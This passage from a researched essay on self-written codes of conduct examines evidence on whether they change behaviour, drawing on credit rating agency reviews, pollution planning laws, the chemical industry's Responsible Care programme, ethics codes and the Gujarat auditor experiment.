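CESR compared the text of each agency's code with 52 provisions of IOSCO's code, using guides from the agencies to find the matching passages. It recorded even small differences. For example, Standard & Poor's did not define the "reasonable period" for which it would keep records. In December 2006, CESR concluded that the codes complied "to a large extent" with IOSCO's. The more serious departures included the treatment of unsolicited ratings, which are ratings that the borrower did not request.

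The evidence on conduct was much weaker, and CESR drew a wrong conclusion from it on one point. Under IOSCO's code, employees who help rate a borrower should not discuss fees with it. The questionnaire asked borrowers whether they had ever negotiated fees with analysts involved in the rating. Everyone who answered said no, and CESR wrote that it was "clear from the survey" that the agencies used separate staff for fee negotiations. Yet DBRS's own code at the time let analysts discuss fees with clients in structured finance, the business of turning pools of loans such as mortgages into securities.

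In May 2007 Fitch wrote to CESR that some of its senior managers and language specialists helped in fee discussions and might also take part in rating discussions. The letter indicates that Fitch had raised this at the Stockholm meeting in June 2006, six months before CESR finished its report. Fitch added that it was not "practical or cost effective" to end the practice completely. In effect, it allowed itself an exception for practicality that IOSCO's provision did not contain. On this point, the agencies' codes were better evidence of their conduct than the survey.

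Several survey respondents thought that the agencies put too few resources into monitoring structured finance ratings after issuing them. Respondents generally knew of no case in which an agency had broken its own code, but two noted that investors could not check this.

The European Commission (2007) welcomed the report and said that the main agencies "generally comply" with IOSCO's code, but acknowledged various deviations. The Commission concluded that no new legislation was necessary, according to the Canadian trade newspaper Investment Executive. The finding of general compliance rested mainly on the wording of codes, and it helped to justify leaving the agencies' conduct unsupervised.

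### The second review and the 2009 regulation

In 2007 many securities backed by risky American mortgages lost much of their value, though the agencies had rated a large number of them highly. The Commission asked CESR to include structured finance in its second review. CESR (2008) also rechecked the provisions it had found to depart from IOSCO's code. Moody's had removed an exception that let analysts with management duties discuss fees. DBRS had rewritten much of its code, Standard & Poor's had changed one provision, and Fitch was still using its code of April 2005. CESR wrote that the agencies had only partially met its expectations.

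CESR also made one small check of conduct. Fitch said that its free website showed anyone which of its ratings were unsolicited. CESR tried several times to find this information there and failed. Fitch blamed technical problems and said that people could get the same details by telephone. The check took little effort and needed no legal powers, and it found a fault that CESR could not have found by reading Fitch's code.

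Otherwise, CESR again relied on information from the agencies and market participants. It asked about staffing, monitoring and conflicts of interest, but in neither review did it sample rating files. It therefore did not test whether:

- analysts had followed the agency's published methods
- they had enough time and information for each rating
- they had advised clients on how to design a security that would get a high rating
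- they had updated old ratings promptly.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, was able to inspect the agencies' records. In July 2008, two months after CESR's second report, the Commission's staff published the results of their examinations of Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which included reading internal emails. The staff found that some agencies appeared to have struggled with the growing number and complexity of structured finance deals, and that the agencies' monitoring of existing ratings seemed less robust than their work on new ones. Respondents to CESR's survey had suspected this weakness in monitoring two years earlier.

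A full conduct review would not necessarily have prevented the bad ratings. An agency can follow its published method and still be wrong if the method underestimates how many homeowners will default together. CESR saw no evidence that regulation would have made a difference to the problems with mortgage securities, but it accepted that voluntary improvements were no longer enough. Market participants told it that the existing system's main weakness was that it had no means of enforcement. CESR proposed an international body to monitor the agencies and "name and shame" those that fell short, with regulation as a fallback.

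The European Union began legislating before it knew whether naming and shaming would work. Legislation was already on its way when CESR (2009) compared the rating agencies' codes with a revised version of IOSCO's in May 2009. The regulation that followed later that year required agencies to register and obey binding rules on conflicts of interest, and it let supervisors demand documents and inspect premises.

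## Do self-written codes change behaviour?

The reviewers of Australian universities and European rating agencies mostly read texts, so they could not tell whether the codes had changed anything. Economists have better evidence on American factories, because federal law has required many of them to report their releases of each listed toxic chemical since 1987. Researchers can use these reports to track a factory's releases before and after it comes under a code, and compare them with those of factories that never did. On this evidence, legally required plans have reduced pollution. Researchers have detected no such reduction from the best-studied voluntary code, the chemical industry's, and it may have increased pollution, although one study found that it prevented accidents.

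### Plans that the law requires

In the 1990s, fourteen American states made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Each factory had to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those that had to plan with those that did not. Plants that had to plan cut their total releases by more and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste.

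These laws let each factory decide what to put in its plan, but not all of them relied on review without approval. Massachusetts, for example, requires outside certification of each plan. Bennear's main result is an average across the fourteen states, so it does not show whether certification had any effect beyond that of the duty to plan.

Bennear found an extra reduction of nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants elsewhere, according to Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. The average plant in Bui's *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (2010) released about 252,000 pounds a year, so the effect looks substantial, though the two samples differ.

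Bennear's result also bears on Coglianese and Lazer's suspicion that a duty to plan would often achieve little unless the state made firms act on their plans. If a duty to plan reduced releases without forcing every factory to act, some factories must have found measures they were willing to take voluntarily. Participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise doubted that planning could go much further. Many thought the largest improvements needed big capital investments, which firms would make only if the government imposed strict standards or specific technology.

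Bennear's main measure counts every pound of chemicals equally, although a pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol. A factory could cut its total and remain just as harmful. The states also chose to pass these laws, and a state concerned about toxic chemicals may press its factories in other ways at the same time.

Bui's study suggests how much such other measures can matter. She followed 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003 and looked at six kinds of state programme to prevent pollution: technical advice, educational outreach, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting. Average releases were 39% lower after a state adopted its first programme than before. Once she allowed for differences between plants and for changes over time, the fall linked to adoption was about 12%, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the effect about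 threefold.

Bui estimated that free technical advice and outreach reduced releases most. If the states that required plans also gave factories free advice, some of the effect that Bennear attributed to planning may have come from the advice. Bui's estimate has a similar problem, because plants with cleaner owners may choose states with active environmental programmes.

### Food hazard plans

The HACCP plans that food processors write are closer to being reviewed without approval, because the United States Department of Agriculture inspects meat plants but does not approve their plans in advance. The department's 1996 rule required the largest plants to comply by January 1998 and smaller ones over the next two years.

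Before the rule, a national survey found salmonella on about 20% of chicken carcasses. In the department's tests, the figure was about 10% over the first three years under the rule, but it had risen to about 16% by 2005. The plants still had their plans, so having a plan was not enough to keep contamination at the lower level.

Even the early fall is weak evidence for the plans. The same rule set performance standards limiting how often carcasses could test positive for salmonella, and plants may have been responding to those. There was also no comparison group, because the rule eventually covered every federally inspected plant. The later tests were meant to check individual plants, not to estimate a national rate.

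A second federal food rule requires juice processors to write hazard plans, which the regulator again does not approve beforehand. Travis Minor and Matt Parrett estimated in 2017 that this rule prevented several hundred illnesses a year. But the rule also requires most processors to reduce the most dangerous microbes in their juice 100,000-fold. Illness figures for a single product are also erratic, because one large outbreak can dominate a year. The food evidence fits the view that required plans help when the law also sets a measurable result, but it does not show how much of the benefit comes from the plans and how much from the required result.

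### The chemical industry's voluntary code

The best evidence on voluntary codes comes from Responsible Care, a programme created in 1989 by the main American chemical trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council. Public opinion of the industry had been falling, and the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, had damaged every chemical company's reputation. The association made the programme a condition of membership, but no law required companies to join.

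The association wrote the codes, so they are self-written only at the level of the industry, but each company set its own targets and decided how to meet them. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the industry had to verify the grades, and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

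King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, then estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size and line of business would normally produce in a given year. They measured how far each plant was above or below that figure.

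They found that companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than expected, were large or well known, or worked in dirtier parts of the industry. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their industry's average. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly changes, but statistically significant.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1990, the yearly reduction in toxicity-weighted releases was about 11 percentage points larger than before for non-members, but only about 2 points larger for members. King and Lenox suggest this may be because the programme directed public attention towards companies outside it. If so, the code may have changed the behaviour of firms that never signed it, and comparing members with non-members would make the code look less effective than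 it was.

When King and Lenox used only changes within the same firm, the estimated effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This check relied on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it had little chance of detecting an effect in either direction. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list the study among those that find voluntary programmes "counter-productive at worst", but King and Lenox themselves called the evidence of slower improvement weak. They were more confident that membership had not sped up improvement.

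### Why comparing members with non-members can mislead

The table shows two invented industries, each with 100 member plants and 100 non-member plants. Without a code, a dirty plant in either industry would release 100 tonnes a year and a clean plant 20 tonnes. The code works in the first industry and does nothing in the second.

| | Dirty plants join for cover | Clean plants join to show off |
|---|---|---|
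| Member plants | 80 dirty, 20 clean | 20 dirty, 80 clean |
| Non-member plants | 20 dirty, 80 clean | 80 dirty, 20 clean |
| True effect of the code on members | 10% cut | None |
| Average release, members | 75.6 tonnes | 36 tonnes |
| Average release, non-members | 36 tonnes | 84 tonnes |
| What a simple comparison suggests | The code more than doubles pollution | The code cuts pollution by 57% |

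A researcher who could tell the two kinds of plant apart would compare dirty members with dirty non-members, and in the first industry would find the correct figures of 90 and 100 tonnes. In practice, the plants may differ in something nobody can observe, such as how much their managers care about pollution. Coglianese and Nash report that one conference participant suspected formal management systems were only a by-product of the attitudes that reduce pollution. If so, requiring every firm to adopt the same system would achieve little.

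Following the same plants over time removes differences that stay constant, but firms that join may already be improving faster than those that don't. A programme for metal finishers, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the industry launched in 1998, shows the problem. The roughly 300 firms that joined had reduced their environmental impact since 1992, the programme's baseline year. But Coglianese and Nash report that Jason Scott Johnston found many of the improvements had come before the programme began, and concluded that its own effect was limited at best.

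Firms with poor records also have reasons to join. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three ways this can undermine a code. Adverse selection means poor performers join because membership makes them look like everyone else. Moral hazard means members relax once the code protects their reputation. Free riding means a firm benefits from the industry's better reputation while leaving the work to others. The protection seems to have had some value for chemical companies. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. An industry can therefore get the protection it wanted from a code even if pollution stays the same.

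### A better comparison, and a worse result

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to address this problem with instrumental variables. An instrument is a factor that affects whether a firm joins but does not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. In their example, Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Since Dow has to do that work anyway, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. Its Louisiana plant then comes under the code for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. If many plants in that position pollute less than similar plants outside the code, the code probably caused the difference.

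The working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. Responsible Care members' pollution was about 20% higher in a comparison that allowed for the plants' recorded characteristics but not for hidden reasons to join. To account for those reasons, the paper also used instruments that worked for companies with only one plant, including whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. With the instruments, the gap fell to between 3% and 5% and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from which firms joined.

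The working paper's uncertainty range, from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, ruled out a large benefit. The published version found more harm. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase that large would cancel roughly four years of reductions.

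The estimate changed too much between versions of the study to be treated as exact. The method also assumes that a company does not apply what it learns at one plant to another. If Dow's engineers in New Jersey found a cheaper way to capture fumes, they would presumably tell their colleagues in Louisiana, and the instrument would no longer be valid. Statistical tests can detect some invalid instruments, but they cannot prove that an instrument is valid. Still, neither version of the study supports the claim that the voluntary code reduced pollution.

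An average can hide improvements at firms that took the code seriously, so in the working paper Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for plants where membership had helped. They found a statistically significant reduction for only about 1% of participating plants. The code worked somewhat better at plants that had polluted more in the past, perhaps because they had easier improvements left to make or faced more pressure from other members.

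Accidents are the main exception to these poor results. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms and found that participation in Responsible Care reduced accidents. The programme included codes on process safety and workers' health as well as pollution, so it may have worked for some risks and failed for others. A plausible reason is that an explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its staff, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a voluntary code has the most effect where the firm already has a strong interest in the result.

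### Did outside certification help?

The industry answered critics of Responsible Care by saying that the programme had changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme had "third-party verification". From 2005, members had to obtain outside certification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox had a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise".

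Studies of the period after certification became compulsory do not show that it reduced emissions. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared members with non-members before and after the change, using instrumental variables to account for firms choosing to join. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

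Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, asked the same question about accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. They used a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members. For example, if members' accident rate fell from 5% to 3% while non-members' fell from 4% to 3%, the estimated effect would be a reduction of one percentage point, because members would probably have improved by the other point anyway. Their estimate was not statistically significant either.

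These results do not prove that certification was useless. Accidents are rare, so even a sample of this size can miss a moderate effect. Some members may have improved before 2005 because they knew certification was coming, in which case the comparison would attribute part of the effect to the earlier period. A simpler explanation is that the outside auditors verify that a company has the management system the programme requires, and a company can have a sound system for setting targets but still set easy ones. Auditors may also be lenient with the companies that pay them, which experiments have tested directly.

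### What firms report about themselves

The American Chemistry Council's published results show how hard it is to judge a code from its owner's figures. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports a 2% increase in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but the 2025 edition reports a 6% reduction since the same year.

Members may have improved in the year between the two editions, but the set of plants may also have changed. The 2024 edition explains that the number of plants reporting these pollutants had risen by 14%. Releases per reporting plant therefore fell by about 11% while the total rose, so the association could truthfully have announced either an increase or a decrease. For sulphur oxides, the 2024 edition reports a 45% cut in emissions and the 2025 edition a 39% cut in emissions intensity, which usually means emissions relative to output,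 so the two figures cannot show whether members did better or worse. Neither edition's headline figures include companies outside the programme, so readers cannot tell how much of any improvement would have happened without it.

Academic studies often depend on firms' own reports too. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey, led by Richard Andrews, about environmental management systems at 3,200 manufacturing plants. Plants that had adopted a system because a customer insisted on it reported more progress on energy use, recycling, spills and leaks than plants without one. The two groups did not differ significantly on other measures. Managers at the plants with a system had just spent time and money on it, which gave them a reason to describe it favourably.

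The toxic release reports are more reliable than an opinion survey, because the law requires them and covers firms with and without codes. But factories produce the numbers themselves, and Bui notes that regulators cannot validate them. She found that penalties for not reporting mostly made no difference, though reported releases fell for substances that regulators could easily monitor. State filing fees tended to go with higher reported releases, perhaps because factories were counting more carefully rather than polluting more.

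Self-reported data usually make a code look more effective than it is when only its members report, but can make it look less effective when all firms report and members are more honest. King and Lenox acknowledge that members of Responsible Care might have reported their emissions more cautiously or accurately than other firms, and so looked dirtier than they were.

### Voluntary schemes outside the chemical industry

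The widest survey of voluntary schemes is *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), by the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity that describes itself as a leading campaigner for policies to protect wildlife. The report opposed the British government's policy of regulating only when alternatives could not work. The RSPB searched the web for published assessments and found enough information to score 161 schemes, just over half of them from the European Union.

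Each scheme received a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to three questions: whether it met its targets, whether the targets were ambitious enough for the policy goal, and whether enough firms took part. The scores were then combined in two ways, by averaging and by multiplying. A scheme that met ambitious targets but attracted hardly any firms would score 1, 1 and 0, giving an average of 0.67 but a product of 0. Multiplying is harsher, but it reflects how little an excellent scheme can do if most of the industry stays out.

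The RSPB found that 82% of schemes scored 0 on at least one question. Of the schemes with enough information on targets, 64% performed poorly, which usually meant missing most of their targets. Schemes did better where other policies supported them or the government credibly threatened to regulate. Of these, 34% had no scores of 0 on the questions assessed, compared with 8% of the rest.

The RSPB is a campaigning conservation charity and may well set a higher standard for ambition than an industry would, so its ambition scores call for caution. The figure for missed targets depends less on opinion, and three academics reviewed a draft of the report. A bigger limitation is that fewer than a fifth of the schemes had enough information for all three scores, and the RSPB could not tell whether the vast majority had caused any change in performance. A scheme can miss an ambitious target and still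 do some good, or meet an easy one that firms would have reached anyway. The survey is good evidence that voluntary schemes often fall short of their own aims, but it provides little evidence of how much they change behaviour.

### Company codes of ethics

Companies' codes of ethics, which cover matters such as bribery, conflicts of interest and the treatment of colleagues, are also mostly voluntary. Where the law does apply, it may require only disclosure. American listed companies, for example, must say whether they have a code of ethics for their senior financial officers and, if not, explain why. The market regulator does not approve the code.

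Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 studies of self-written codes in 2008. They reported that 35% found codes effective, 16% found a weak relationship between codes and behaviour, 33% found no significant relationship and 14% had mixed results. One study found that a code could be counterproductive. Kaptein and Schwartz attributed the disagreement partly to weak data and methods, and partly to researchers defining codes and effectiveness differently. One researcher may count a code as effective if employees know what it says, another only if misconduct falls.

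Counting studies in this way also gives a small survey the same weight as a large one. Suppose a code reduces the share of employees who break the rules from 10% to 8%, preventing a fifth of the misconduct. About nine in ten studies that compare 200 employees with a code and 200 without one would still find no statistically significant difference, so the 33% is not the share of codes that fail.

Other weaknesses in the research make codes look more effective than they are. Many studies ask employees how they behave, how they think their colleagues behave or what they would do in imagined situations. Training on a code teaches people which answers the company wants, so their answers can improve even if their behaviour doesn't. Companies that already care about ethics may also be more likely to adopt a code, which is the same problem as clean factories joining an environmental scheme.

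Maira Babri, Bruce Davidson and Sven Helin later reviewed 100 empirical papers on company codes, all published between mid-2005 and mid-2016. They grouped the papers by theme and did not estimate an overall effect, so their review has no newer figure to compare with Kaptein and Schwartz's 35%.

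## What separates the codes that work from those that do not?

A code can change what its author does even if nobody has approved it. Writing the code may reveal improvements that save money. Once it is published, a court may hold the author to its promises, and the author may lose customers because of a reviewer's findings. The government may also bring in stricter rules if the code fails. Where none of this happens, the likely result is symbolic compliance, adopting a code for appearance without changing practice.

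### The price of keeping a promise

Suppose a firm cares only about money. Let C be the yearly cost of following its code and S the yearly savings it found while writing it. Let p be the probability that someone detects a breach, F the penalty and R the loss from damage to the firm's reputation. The firm follows the code if

C − S < p × (F + R).

The reputational loss is multiplied by p because customers cannot react to a breach that nobody has found.

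For example, if following a code costs a firm £300,000 a year and planning has revealed savings of £100,000, the net cost is £200,000. If the penalty and the reputational loss are £1 million each and the chance of detection is 5%, the expected loss from breaking the code is £100,000, so the firm breaks it. Doubling the penalty raises the expected loss only to £150,000. If the penalty stays at £1 million but the chance of detection rises to 15%, the expected loss is £300,000 and the firm complies. But many self-written codes, such as those of Irish food buyers, carry no penalty. Without one, even a 15% chance of detection produces an expected loss of only £150,000, and the firm breaks the code.

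A threat of legislation can make up the difference. If a new law would cost this firm £6 million, and breaking the code makes the law one percentage point more likely, the expected loss rises by £60,000, to £210,000, just enough to make it comply. In an industry of 500 firms, one firm's breach would hardly change the likelihood of a law, so each firm could leave compliance to the others. This may be why self-regulation tends to work best in small, close-knit industries. McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin (2019) report this finding, by Coglianese and Mendelson, in *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives*, their review of about 100 sources for the British government.

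A firm that writes its own code can also reduce C by promising less. McEntaggart and colleagues cite a Canadian programme that was too lenient in parts because industry co-sponsored it, and studies of food and alcohol marketing where industry-defined standards were weak. A firm can follow such a code perfectly without doing anything new. But lower standards sometimes attract more firms, and small improvements by many firms can be worth more than large ones by a few.

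Of the mechanisms, savings from planning depend least on outsiders, and they may explain some of the reductions that Bennear found. Small firms may lack the staff to look for these savings. McEntaggart and colleagues conclude that advice and training improve compliance, particularly among small and medium-sized firms. One study in their review found that factories improved more when their auditors were highly trained, probably because such auditors could give better advice.

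### Which promises can a court enforce?

All companies have a reason to hide bad news and exaggerate good news about themselves, as Johnston points out in a working paper on firms' environmental, health and safety claims. Outside certification doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the public then needs a reason to trust the certifier. Legal liability for false statements could give both companies and certifiers a reason to be accurate.

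Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, breaking a code can count as a misleading practice only if the trader has indicated that the code binds it and the commitment is firm and verifiable. The breach must also be likely to affect what an average consumer decides to buy. A promise to test every batch before sale could meet these conditions, but a promise to "put safety first" probably could not.

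American courts have drawn a similar line between aspirations and factual claims. Mark Hurd, the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken the company's standards of conduct. Shareholders sued, arguing that the company had misled them by promoting those standards. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because it regarded the code as aspirational. In California, a campaigner accused Nike of making false factual claims about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's supreme court let the case proceed in 2002, and Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, before any court had decided whether the claims were false.

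A precise promise exposes a firm to more legal risk than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer will prefer vague wording. Enforcement can therefore make existing promises more reliable but lead firms to write less useful ones in future. These cases show which promises a court might enforce, but not how often the prospect of a lawsuit makes firms keep them.

### Reputation and symbolic compliance

A firm can improve its reputation by announcing a policy, even if it never carries the policy out. James Westphal and Edward Zajac showed this in 1998 with American companies that announced long-term incentive plans for their executives. Share prices tended to rise after the announcements, whether or not the companies went on to use the plans. Investors could not easily see whether a company had followed through.

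Firms may also concentrate on whatever outsiders notice. McEntaggart and colleagues describe a study by Potoski and Prakash in which adopting a voluntary environmental programme was associated with some reduction in air pollution but no significant reduction in water pollution. Potoski and Prakash suggested that water pollution was less visible and so did less damage to a firm's reputation. Visibility was also a problem for a French food safety scheme, whose members could not charge consumers more because consumers did not recognise its logo.

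Reputation seems to have worked for British eggs. After public alarm about salmonella reduced egg sales, producers introduced the Lion Quality code in 1998, which required vaccination of hens, stricter hygiene and regular independent audits. About 85% of British eggs now come from producers in the scheme. In 2017 the Food Standards Agency decided that people vulnerable to infection could safely eat these eggs raw or lightly cooked. Producers had a strong reason to make the code work because shoppers could stop buying eggs at any time. But vaccination protects hens whatever the farmer's motive, so the scheme's success may be due as much to vaccination as to reputation.

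Publishing performance data can work even without much public interest. The American register of toxic releases was meant to shame factories into polluting less. A detailed study by Kraft and others, summarised by McEntaggart and colleagues, found that the register contributed to improvements, but that the public showed little interest and companies did not seem to care much what the public thought. Regulators used the data most, for example to decide where to enforce the law. In terms of the formula, publication probably raised p more than R.

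### Inspections and threats

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when firms keep their promises to police themselves. They followed a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Firms made these promises under the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for firms that look for, report and correct their own violations.

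Short and Toffel distinguished regulatory surveillance, such as frequent inspections, from explicit threats of sanctions. Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves if they and their competitors were under heavy surveillance. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat. Facilities with a history of poor compliance, which most needed to improve, were significantly less likely to follow through.

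The result on surveillance fits the formula, because inspections raise the chance of detection. Inspecting competitors may also help, because a firm then worries less about rivals undercutting it by cheating. Short and Toffel also argue that the legal environment affects whether managers feel they ought to comply, a motive the formula leaves out.

The study was observational, and regulators choose whom to inspect. If they mostly chose plants with bad records, the true benefit of surveillance could be larger than the study suggests. The result on threats is harder to interpret. Firms that promise to improve only when a regulator threatens them may be the least willing to change, and might have done even worse without the threat.

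The RSPB's survey of voluntary schemes seems to conflict with Short and Toffel's findings, because schemes did better where the government credibly threatened to regulate or other policies supported them. But the RSPB considered the threat of a new law for a whole industry, while Short and Toffel considered the threat of sanctions against individual facilities. A threatened law may get an industry to write a code without getting each firm to follow it. Héritier and Eckert, cited by McEntaggart and colleagues, found that industries were more willing to regulate themselves when outside regulation was possible, but that more government control did not appear to improve performance.

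McEntaggart and colleagues conclude from the case of British pub companies that even an explicit threat of legislation may not be enough to change behaviour. These companies own pubs and lease them to tenants. In response to concerns that they were taking advantage of their tenants, the government encouraged the companies to improve their own codes of practice. They missed the government's deadline and made no progress when given a second chance, and statutory rules followed in 2016. One possible reason the threat failed is that the second chance made it less credible. The companies also had less to fear from the market than egg producers did, because a tenant can't leave a lease as easily as a shopper can stop buying eggs.

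### Changing who pays the auditor

An inspection raises the chance of detection only if the inspector reports accurately. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends the results to the state's pollution board. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying only about 24,000 on average, so many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

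Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of the plants and made four changes there:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
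- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also repeated readings at some of these plants without telling the auditors in advance. The auditors had reported 7% of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, as above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

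The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants under the new one. The difference therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not from hiring more honest auditors.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, so a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a plant could make that cut and still be far over the limit. Overall, the share of readings within the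 limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the estimated reduction shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. These plants had the most to fear from an honest audit because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants. The reduction was also clearest for water pollution, where Potoski and Prakash had found no significant improvement under a voluntary programme. The low public visibility of water pollution probably matters less when an auditor measures the discharge and reports it to a regulator that can impose penalties.

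Honest reports do little good unless someone acts on them. According to Pande (2016), a teaching case about the scheme, manufacturers had complained that the board never acted on the audit reports. In 2010 the Gujarat High Court refused to scrap the scheme and ordered the board to use the reports. The order applied to plants in both halves of the experiment, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between them, but it may have made plants take accurate reports more seriously.

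The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. The bonus for accuracy started later, and reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the timing was not random. Random assignment and central payment probably depend on each other, since a plant that still chose its auditor could look for a lenient one no matter who paid the fee.

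More frequent inspection does not always make up for a lack of honest auditing. In a companion experiment published in 2018, the board doubled its inspection rate at some plants by adding random visits, but compliance rose only slightly. The board's inspectors had been choosing the plants most likely to deserve a heavy penalty, whereas the random visits mostly reached plants that were not extreme polluters. The extra visits therefore did little to raise the penalty that extreme polluters could expect.

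The Gujarat plants had to meet limits set by the state, not promises they had written themselves, so the audit experiment is only indirect evidence about self-written codes, though it is strong evidence about how to make conduct reviews honest. It also offers one possible reason why compulsory certification did not measurably improve Responsible Care. A research review that McEntaggart and colleagues summarise found that outside monitors are more lenient when the firm pays them directly, when they face more competition and when they have a long relationship with the firm.

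In 2012, Gujarat's board formally approved changes along the lines of the experiment, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines require auditors to be assigned at random.

### Are explanations for departures informative?

Another way to make a code effective is to let organisations depart from it if they publicly explain why. Britain introduced this approach, known as "comply or explain", for listed companies in 1992. Their boards have to state whether they follow each provision of a national corporate governance code, such as having different people as chairman and chief executive. Shareholders are supposed to judge the explanations, and no regulator has to approve them.

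Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the code increased, but companies that departed from it often gave investors standard explanations with little information. The European Commission reported a similar problem in 2011, citing a study of several member states in which more than 60% of departures lacked a sufficient explanation. A company can meet the formal requirement by writing "the board considers this arrangement appropriate" without telling shareholders why.

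Shareholders do not seem to penalise poor explanations much. Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li found in 2006 that investors appeared to tolerate departures from the code when a company was performing well financially. If investors look at the share price instead of the explanation, a board has little reason to explain its departures well.

Good explanations for departing from a code can still be informative. Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing performed better than all the others, including those that complied fully. A reviewer who simply counts departures may therefore give low marks to well-run companies. The finding does not show that departing made these companies successful, since a successful company may find it easier to justify unusual arrangements.

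Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, gave an explanation that readers could check when it departed from the British code. In 2008 it made its chief executive, Stuart Rose, chairman as well, and said the arrangement would end in 2011, after it had found a successor. This gave investors a date against which to judge the company, even if they disagreed with the decision. Rose handed over the chief executive's job in 2010. Since 2012, companies that depart from the code have been asked to give the background and reason, say how they are reducing any extra risk, and, if the departure is temporary, state when they expect to comply.

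An explanation can also reveal conduct that outsiders have missed, as Fitch's letter about fee discussions did. But Fitch's excuse of impracticality was hard to test without cost figures.

### Does surveillance make firms less honest?

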